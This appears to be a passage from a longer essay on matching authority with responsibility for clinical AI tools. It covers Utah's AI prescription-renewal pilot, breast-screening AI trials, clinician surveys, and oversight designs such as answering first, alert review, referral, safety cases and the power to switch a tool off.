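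The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how an AI can renew a prescription. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The software matches the name and checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for anything more recent. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks what the drug is for and whether it works, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI, and both patient and pharmacist can ask for a physician.

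The software can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of drugs it can renew, which began with 192, still covers a wide range of risk. It includes vitamin C, birth control, antidepressants, steroids, the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. These drugs differ greatly on the severity axis of the FDA's risk grid, but the software acts with the same degree of independence for all of them.

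Physicians' review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals, each month |

The review protects the patient whose prescription is being renewed only in phase one. Suppose that in phase three the software renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and 20 of them are unsafe. A reviewer who samples 5% to 10% would expect to see one or two of the 20. That might be enough to reveal a problem with the software, but the other patients would already have their pills.

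Phase one also covers only 250 patients across 192 drugs, or about 1.3 patients per drug. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, but the agreement specifies 250 patients in total.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31% of the AI's referrals were overly cautious.

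Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and that at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Out of 1,000 requests, that would be about 720 recommended renewals, of which the first physician questioned 65 and both questioned about 22. The 97% is a generous measure because the second physician reviewed only renewals the first had questioned, which could only raise the rate of agreement.

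Doctronic's own physicians supplied these data, though the state has begun an independent review. A bigger limitation is that they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a woman takes apixaban and doesn't know that her kidneys have got worse since her doctor chose the dose. She tells the software that nothing has changed. The reviewing physician reads the same answers and agrees with the renewal, so the case counts as a success. An independent record could have revealed the problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, lists stronger requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

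The software may still do better than ordinary care. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. A doctor who approves forty renewals between appointments may ask none of the questions the AI asks. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, replied in a letter to the medical board's chair that a renewal can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. That is a reason to ask good questions, but a doctor who approves the request with a click misses that chance too.

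After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The absence of serious incidents is encouraging but proves little at this scale. If one patient in 500 were seriously harmed, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing no such case among the first 250.

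### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah's agreement with Doctronic gives the company some of the responsibility along with the authority. It makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and it preserves patients' right to sue the company. Doctronic must submit monthly reports that include any adverse outcome it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and the state can also demand changes.

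A renewal still carries a prescriber's name, but the state has agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only part in it is to be that named prescriber. This is fair to the clinician, who hasn't decided anything, but it also means that no individual's licence depends on the decision being sound. If the software makes poor decisions, the state can modify or cancel the trial, but there is no licence to suspend as there would be with a careless doctor.

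Doctronic told Fortune that it has a malpractice policy covering the AI, but the agreement does not list malpractice insurance among the company's obligations. A policy would pay a patient only up to its limits, and only if the company is at fault. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled whether the company would be responsible in the way a signing doctor is. According to the state's slides, the pilot's terms have since changed to clarify liability.

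The monitoring depends on the company hearing about harm. If the woman on apixaban has a bleed, she will go to an emergency department, where staff may not know that software renewed her prescription. Unless she or the hospital tells Doctronic or the state, the monthly report won't include the bleed.

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter saying that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asking the state to suspend the trial. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a good answer for phase one, but the board was mainly concerned about what happens when physicians stop reviewing renewals before they are issued. The trial was still in phase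 one in August, and the state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

Mello also warned of "scope creep" in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Once a state has accepted a system, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than at the start. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs if the system proves safe, but so far the state has removed drugs from the written list. An open change to that list is also easier to examine than the unnoticed drift in the invented hospital.

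Utah has approved other trials. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), software from Nolla Health began prescribing new acne treatments on 5 October, with eight creams and gels to choose from. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and at least 10% a month from then on. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and the board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second renewal service (August AI) and software that drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has also signed agreements with two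 large health systems and that third-party evaluators will oversee the work.

Starting a treatment is a bigger step than renewing one because no clinician has yet judged that the drug suits the patient. Nolla's trial may still be the safer of the two, even though its software decides more, because the worst likely effects of an acne cream are redness and peeling.

### AI in breast screening

Much better evidence on what happens when AI takes over part of a decision comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Three large studies gave AI part of this work:

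| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found with AI and without |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden, about 106,000 women | Decided whether one or two radiologists read the scan, and marked suspicious areas | 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden, about 55,600 women | Replaced one of the two readers | 261 and 250 in the same women |
| PRAIM, Germany, about 463,000 women | Labelled scans as normal, and warned radiologists who passed a scan it found suspicious | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 women |

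Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble, so a higher detection rate isn't automatically good. If the AI were finding harmless cancers and missing dangerous ones, interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, should increase. In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of less than 20%, so the result met their test, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers known by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was about the same.

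MASAI cut reading by 44%, from 2 human readings per scan to about 1.1. The AI had real authority because its score meant that most women's scans got only one human reader, but it never cleared anyone without a human reader.

ScreenTrustCAD is closer to a test of AI acting by itself. Two radiologists and the AI all read every scan, so the researchers could work out what each combination would have found. The AI alone would have found 246 cancers, almost as many as the two radiologists' 250. However, radiologists still discussed every suspicious scan before recalling a woman, and the AI-only result is calculated, because no women were screened by the AI alone. The researchers also couldn't compare interval cancers between the combinations, because all three readers read every woman's scan.

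In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the AI had labelled normal, while the AI's warnings led radiologists to find 204 cancers they had first passed over. A programme that stopped humans from reading the "normal" scans would have missed those 20 cancers or found them later. PRAIM wasn't randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the AI, so its higher detection rate is weaker evidence than MASAI's.

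These studies are strong evidence against the general claim that giving AI more authority raises risk. In MASAI, an AI that set how much human attention each scan received did at least as well as two radiologists on every main measure. But the AI had limited authority, and the conditions were unusually good.

### Why the screening trials went well

The AI in these studies looked at one kind of image for one disease, in women who were mostly well and within a set age range. The eye system has a similarly narrow task. Doctronic's software, by contrast, handles about 190 drugs for dozens of conditions, and each renewal needs several judgements about the patient, based mainly on the patient's own answers.

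The researchers could also measure the errors. Breast screening programmes invite the same women back, and cancer registries record the cancers that appear in between, so a missed cancer eventually gets counted whether or not anyone suspected the AI. The Utah agreement has no comparable way to link each renewal to later hospital visits. Doctronic can measure how often its physicians agree with the software, but a patient can still have a bad outcome when they agree.

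The programme also sent every suspicious scan to radiologists, and in MASAI a radiologist read the unsuspicious ones too, so the AI didn't have to identify cases it couldn't handle. Utah's software has to identify most of these cases itself. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, but a patient who feels well has little reason to, and the pharmacist may have no more information about the patient's kidneys than the software has.

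A tool with a narrow task must still meet the other two conditions. The chest X-ray tool has a narrow task, and Qure.ai published its error rates for that task. But at night, an unflagged patient had no route to a radiologist, and nobody measured how often someone was wrongly sent home because of the flags.

### What prescribers would accept

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe about AI that prescribes without a clinician signing off. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Only 23.5% supported the most popular use, renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. For patients with complex conditions, 14% supported such renewals. Support for new prescriptions, or for renewing high-risk drugs, was 5% or less.

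About two thirds of respondents said they would not allow AI to prescribe unless it stopped and passed the case to a clinician whenever its confidence was low. They also thought an AI with badly calibrated confidence would be less safe than one with no such mechanism. This makes sense because a system that reports high confidence when it is wrong will keep the cases it should hand over, while people believe the safeguard is working.

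LaRocco and colleagues also distinguished between two reasons for doubt. When good evidence supports several treatments, 71% of the clinicians wanted to see the options side by side. When the AI has data on too few similar patients, 47% wanted it to make no recommendation and show only the patient's data, while 37% still wanted the options. Withholding the recommendation fits the evidence on anchoring, since a guess based on too little data can still influence a doctor.

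The survey described a patient harmed by an AI's prescription, and in all four versions of the story the clinicians held organisations more responsible than individuals. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed the case and agreed. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can see how sure the AI is. But in that version the clinician had also made the decision, which may explain the result just as well.

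The respondents came mostly from one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The survey also measures what clinicians would tolerate, not what is safe. Two thirds wanted an escalation mechanism, but that doesn't prove that it prevents harm.

Doctors and nurses in Germany expect to remain responsible even if AI does more of the work, according to interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026). The interviews were about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves, such as booking a referral, sending the documents and arranging the follow-up. The participants were fairly comfortable with agents doing scheduling and paperwork, but much less so with tasks that needed clinical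 judgement.

The participants also doubted that agents would save as much work as promised. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said, because somebody has to watch what the system does. A physician said he would still be responsible if something went wrong, even if the system had made the decision. Few such systems are in use, so Mache and colleagues mostly recorded expectations, and the participants had volunteered. If these expectations are right, a nurse will be responsible for steps she didn't see an agent carry out while she was attending to someone else.

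### Hospitals and frontier AI companies

Hospitals are now arguing with frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models, over who would control AI agents and be responsible for them. In October 2026, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a *Newsweek* conference that many health systems were in a "standoff" with the labs over these questions. He said that the health system is currently the responsible party, as reported in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). Hospitals were deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks, and particularly feared that an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

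Responsibility is difficult to divide because the hospital using an AI agent and the lab that trained its model each control only part of what it does. Suppose an agent arranges follow-up after patients leave hospital, and it cancels a woman's repeat scan because it mistakes her for another patient. The hospital decides which records the agent can open and whether it can cancel appointments without approval. The lab may be able to change the model's behaviour with an update. After the mistake, the hospital can shut the agent out of its booking system but probably can't find out why it chose the wrong patient. The lab may be able to investigate the model but not see the hospital's records. A contract that makes the hospital answer for everything leaves it responsible for behaviour it can't inspect, while a contract that puts everything on the lab makes it responsible for permissions it didn't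 set.

Anderson gave only one side's account of the dispute, and the article includes no reply from the labs. He thought shared liability might settle the dispute, and said Utah was considering it. He took Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a sign that technology companies might accept some liability.

Developers may accept liability for narrow products. Digital Diagnostics could accept liability for its eye system partly because it knew from a trial roughly how many patients the system would miss. An insurer can price that risk. The risk of a general-purpose agent would be much harder to price because its tasks vary from one hospital to the next. Doctronic's insurance policy covers an AI that renews a fixed list of drugs, so it is weak evidence that a frontier lab would accept the same responsibility.

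## Ways to match authority with responsibility

A contract or an insurance policy can settle who pays after an AI tool's mistake, but neither helps anyone catch the mistake before it reaches the patient. To do that, hospitals and software makers have to change how the tool fits into clinical work. Researchers have tested several software designs for this. There is much less evidence for organisational remedies, but they address problems that no screen design can fix, such as an output that nobody is responsible for.

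### Recording the clinician's judgement first

Hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded a judgement can prevent anchoring, and so keep the decision with the doctor who has to answer for it. The doctor seeing the breathless woman would have to write down his own diagnoses before the assistant's "pneumonia" appeared. Anyone reviewing the case could also tell from the record whether a mistake began with him or with the software.

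*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared using an AI before and after making a diagnosis. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could see the AI's diagnoses before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise. The software also produced a table of where physician and AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. This partly addresses the complaint by Lawton and colleagues that a disagreement without an explanation does not help the doctor.

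Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16).

Answering first therefore didn't improve the physicians' diagnoses and may have made them slightly worse. But the AI was better at these cases than the physicians, so anything that drew them toward its answers would raise their scores. Answering first is meant to help when the AI is wrong, and the trial didn't test those cases separately. In the CORA experiment everyone answered first, and wrong advice still led physicians to give up some correct answers.

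The trial also exposed a problem with the AI's independence. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when its input included them, and 3% of the time when it didn't. A second opinion that copies the first is worse than none, because the doctor takes the agreement as confirmation. In principle, this is easy to fix by having the software send the model only the case and add the doctor's answer later.

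Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. A doctor on a busy shift could also bypass the safeguard by typing anything to make the AI's answer appear.

Another option is for the software to give no recommendation. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a diabetes tool could predict blood test results or the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and leave the doctor and patient to choose. The doctor and patient still can't check the predictions, though.

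### Alerts only for likely errors

Another approach is to reverse the usual roles, so that the clinician does the work and the software reviews it, flagging only what looks like a mistake. This suits clinicians who don't have time to check an AI's output on every patient.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers treat patients after a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult used GPT-4o to read the record as they typed. It showed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns, and clinicians could ignore it.

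Within 14 days, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% CI 0.55 to 1.08). The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

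Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care recover with little treatment, so even much better reasoning may barely change their outcomes. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients.

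Independent doctors rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group more highly. Some of that improvement may come from the AI's writing, because clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record.

The most useful result for this remedy comes from the doctors' review of 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 safe and appropriate and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those 716 include all 195 cases of full compliance, the reviewers judged 521 of the 805 departures from the advice unjustified. So the software was fairly good at finding problems, but clinicians often didn't fix them.

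A hospital could require clinicians to give a reason for ignoring a red alert, or send the alert to a second clinician. Either step would take time and might lead staff to click through alerts without considering them. Strong and colleagues found studies in which frequent false alarms added to the work of review. A clinician may also take a green signal as approval, the same danger as with the missing flag in the emergency department. Reviewing red alerts can't show how often green signals were wrong.

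### Referring uncertain cases

A tool can also abstain, meaning it gives no answer and passes the case to a person. This prevents the tool from being used for patients it can't handle, without requiring clinicians to review every case. Abstaining works only if the tool can identify the cases where its answer would be doubtful.

Suppose a tool would make 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and it refers the 200 cases it is least sure about for review. If those 200 contain 35 of the errors, only 15 remain among the other 800, an error rate of about 2%. But if the tool's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 will contain only about 10 of the errors. The hospital will have paid for 200 reviews, and the error rate among the other 800 cases will still be about 5%.

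*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes ASHABot, a working system in India that answers questions from community health workers who have had only a few weeks of training. When ASHABot can't answer a question, it sends it to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply, and it saves their answer for future use.

A tool can also leave part of a decision to the doctor. The lung cancer software that Wang and colleagues tested lists the treatments worth considering, what doctors must find out before starting each one, and what to do if the preferred plan isn't possible. For one frail patient with a suspected recurrence, it ranked cautious radiotherapy first but called for doctors to confirm the recurrence and test how much treatment the lungs could take. If the results were bad, it proposed gentler care. A doctor can check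 each step of such a plan separately.

Referral fails if it comes too late. Lawton and colleagues note that in many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact, which left the driver responsible but unable to act. A medical tool creates much the same problem if it refers a deteriorating patient to a radiologist who doesn't start work until eight in the morning. Before switching on a tool that abstains, a hospital needs to know how many cases it will refer, at what hours, and who will be there to take them.

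### AI takes the history, a physician authorises the advice

Vedadi and colleagues built a version of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, that asks a patient about symptoms and history but may not give advice. A second program screens each reply and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or recommendation for that patient. The system then drafts a note and a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this after the conversation instead of watching it live.

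Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also took histories under the same rules. The AI's leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the physicians and 63% for the other group. The AI avoided giving individual advice in 90% of scenarios. Supervising took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

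Independent raters judged that the supervising physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 AI scenarios and made them worse in 13. But the supervisors and raters may have wanted different things from a note. Some edits shortened it or removed the reasons for a diagnosis, which a supervisor might consider tidier even if a rater wanted those reasons included.

The supervisors were much better at correcting details the AI had invented or recorded incorrectly, probably because they could check these against the transcript but had no independent evidence about the diagnosis. However, the transcript can't show them what the AI failed to ask. The AI covered 64% of the listed warning signs, more than either group of clinicians, but if it never asks about a swollen calf, for example, the supervisor reads a history that looks complete but doesn't mention one.

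The scenarios also favoured the AI. The clinicians had no training in taking a history by text without giving advice, which is an unusual way for a doctor to work. Supervisors found reviewing tiring, partly because the AI's notes were long, and some wanted to contact the patient themselves.

Google has since tried AMIE with real patients before their clinic visits. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched every conversation live and could interrupt if there was an immediate risk of harm to someone, if the AI caused serious distress, if something said could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. This gives the physician real control but occupies them for the whole conversation. The French telehealth service Alan chose a middle course for its chatbot, Mo. A general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes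 and can edit it or take over the conversation.

In April 2026, Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli announced Google DeepMind's research on an "AI co-clinician" that would also work under a physician's authority. The Decoder reported that experienced physicians still did better than the system in simulations, particularly at spotting critical warning signs. Missed warning signs are the omissions that a supervisor reading afterwards is least able to notice.

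### A named owner and a deadline

None of these designs helps if nobody acts on the output. For each kind of output, a hospital can name the person who must act, set a deadline, and say who takes over if the deadline passes. Mo's 15-minute rule does this for chatbot replies. For the woman whose X-ray for a suspected broken rib showed a possible lung nodule, the hospital might make one nurse responsible for telling her within a week and booking the repeat scan. A supervisor would get a list of any patients still waiting.

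The owner should be a person on a rota, with a deputy, because a message sent to a whole department may go unread. The owner also needs the authority and time to do the work. Otherwise, they can be blamed for work they had no way to do. If a hospital won't give the nurse the 100 hours a year needed to handle the nodules, it should turn off the nodule detector.

### Safety cases and the NHS standards

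A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. Its working document is a *hazard log*, which lists what could go wrong, how it could harm a patient, what prevents it, and who is responsible for each safeguard. To prepare a safety case, a hospital has to compare the tool's stated task with how staff will use it.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two legally binding safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the makers of the software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both require the organisation concerned to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The organisation must also keep a hazard log, write a safety case report, and review both documents when the system changes.

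For the chest X-ray tool, one entry in the log would be "doctor discharges a patient with a pneumothorax because the scan has no flag". Qure.ai could foresee that some users might misread a missing flag, and it should record that in its own log. But only the hospital knows that it has no radiologist on site at night and that its emergency doctors can see the worklist. The two standards require the maker to pass on what it knows about the software and the hospital to add local details like these.

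A safety case can also cover software that no regulator has examined. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial had to rely on its own safeguards.

Lawton and colleagues cite separate NHS England guidance that a health professional must take the final decision. That rule makes someone answerable for the decision but doesn't address whether that person can detect an error. In a good hazard log, "a doctor checks the result" would not count as a safeguard until someone had confirmed that the doctor could detect errors.

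It is hard to test whether hospitals with safety cases harm fewer patients, and the argument for them rests largely on their use in industries such as nuclear power. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe. A hospital that has already paid for a tool may also assume that it is safe.

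### Monitoring for scope drift

The safety case describes how staff are supposed to use the tool, so somebody has to check whether they still use it that way. Counting injuries is too slow, because the department could go a year or more without one. Changes in how staff use the tool leave much more evidence. Suppose 150 patients a month go home from the emergency department at night after a chest X-ray, and 15 leave before anyone has opened the image. The hospital could see that within a month from the times in its records, probably long before a patient collapsed.

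The clinical safety officer can decide in advance to investigate if, for example, more than two patients in a month leave this way. The check takes little effort once someone has written the query, but a doctor can satisfy it by opening the image for a second. So the officer also needs to ask the night staff what they think a missing flag means.

Access to a tool can spread by accident too. In the Kenyan trial, a settings error gave AI Consult to some clinicians in the comparison group. The researchers noticed and corrected it because they were tracking who had the tool. A hospital that isn't running a trial may not keep track of this.

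### Authority to switch the tool off

A clinician who must answer for a tool's results should be able to stop using it. They should be able to ignore its output for a single patient without having to justify it at length, and someone on duty needs the authority to turn the tool off at once for the whole department. It makes sense for turning it off to be easier than turning it back on. For example, a senior doctor could switch off the tool's flags at three in the morning on a suspicion, and the safety officer would decide later whether to restore them.

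The Kenyan trial had an independent safety board that reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the study. Hospitals rarely have a similar board for routine software. The authority to suspend a tool is useless if the department can't run without it. If a hospital has cut its night staff because the software does part of their work, whoever switches it off will have to find another way to cover that work before morning. Practising for a few hours without the tool would show whether the fallback works.

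### The chest X-ray tool with its duties assigned

The invented hospital could start by hiding the flags from the emergency department and sending them to a radiologist who reads from home at night. The tool would then be back to its stated task. The other duties might look like this:

| Task | Owner | Check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put urgent adult scans first | Lead radiologist, with the maker answering for faults in the software | Monthly comparison of flags with radiologists' reports, for each patient group | Read scans in order of arrival |
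| Read flagged scans at night within 30 minutes | Radiologist on call at home | Radiographer phones if no report arrives in time | Emergency doctor reads the image, and treats an unstable patient without waiting |
| Decide whether a patient with chest pain or breathlessness goes home | Emergency doctor | Radiologist on call reads the scan first, flagged or not | Patient stays until there is a report |
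| Decide whether any other patient goes home | Emergency doctor | Doctor opens the image and records a reading | Ask the radiologist on call |
| Handle scans of children and scans the software can't process | Radiographer | Worklist shows "not assessed", so nobody mistakes them for unflagged scans | Radiographer phones the radiologist if the case is urgent |
| Compare the morning's reports with the night's discharges by 10 a.m. | Named emergency consultant on the day shift | Daily list of reports nobody has acknowledged | Named deputy calls the patient back |
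| Watch for drift and review every software update | Clinical safety officer | Monthly count of patients who left before anyone opened the image | Any senior doctor on duty can switch the flags off |

Under this arrangement, the software still doesn't flag the scan of the man with chest pain, but because of his symptoms, it goes to a radiologist before he leaves. The radiologist could miss the pneumothorax too, since the ones software misses are often faint. In that case, the emergency doctor has relied on a specialist's report and can reasonably be held responsible for that decision.

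Suppose the hospital takes 3,000 of its 10,000 chest X-rays at night, and 60 of those show a pneumothorax. At the accuracy Qure.ai reported, the software flags about 164 scans for pneumothorax and misses about three of the 60. If 200 of the night patients have sudden chest pain or breathlessness, and one in five of them has a pneumothorax, about two of the three misses will be in that group. The radiologist would read the 164 flagged scans plus about 156 unflagged ones from those 200 patients. At five minutes each, these would take 27 hours a year, compared with 250 hours for all 3,000.

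The real cost is higher because the hospital has to pay someone to be available all night. The hospital also accepts that about one patient a year with a pneumothorax may go home on the emergency doctor's reading alone, and that the day consultant will have to call that patient back.

### Checking and the time saved

Since every check uses some of the time a tool saves, a hospital has to choose which outputs to check. Suppose software that drafts replies to patients saves a doctor 60 seconds per message before any checking, and comparing a draft with the patient's record takes 80 seconds. If the doctor checks a share *q* of the drafts, the time saved per message is:

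60 − 80*q* seconds

The software stops saving time once the doctor checks more than three quarters of the drafts. Checking a random quarter keeps 40 of the 60 seconds saved but covers only a quarter of the errors. If messages about medicines, test results and new symptoms make up a quarter of the total, checking those instead would take the same effort and might cover most of the dangerous errors. That quarter would include the message from the woman on warfarin who asked about ibuprofen. The rule fails when a patient describes a dangerous problem as a routine request.

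Time savings are also uncertain, even before adding time for checks. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of clinicians working with language models and found no overall difference in time, with results ranging from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Documentation improved, but factual error rates remained high, at about 26% to 36%. A hospital that skips checks because it is counting on the time saved may miss these errors and save no time.

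A hospital should therefore count the time spent on checks when it decides whether to buy a tool. If checking takes up all the time the tool saves, the tool is worth buying only if it improves care. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult. The model cost about four cents per patient to run, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Those savings are a decent reason to keep using the tool, but they don't justify giving each clinician more patients, since the median consultation was no shorter.
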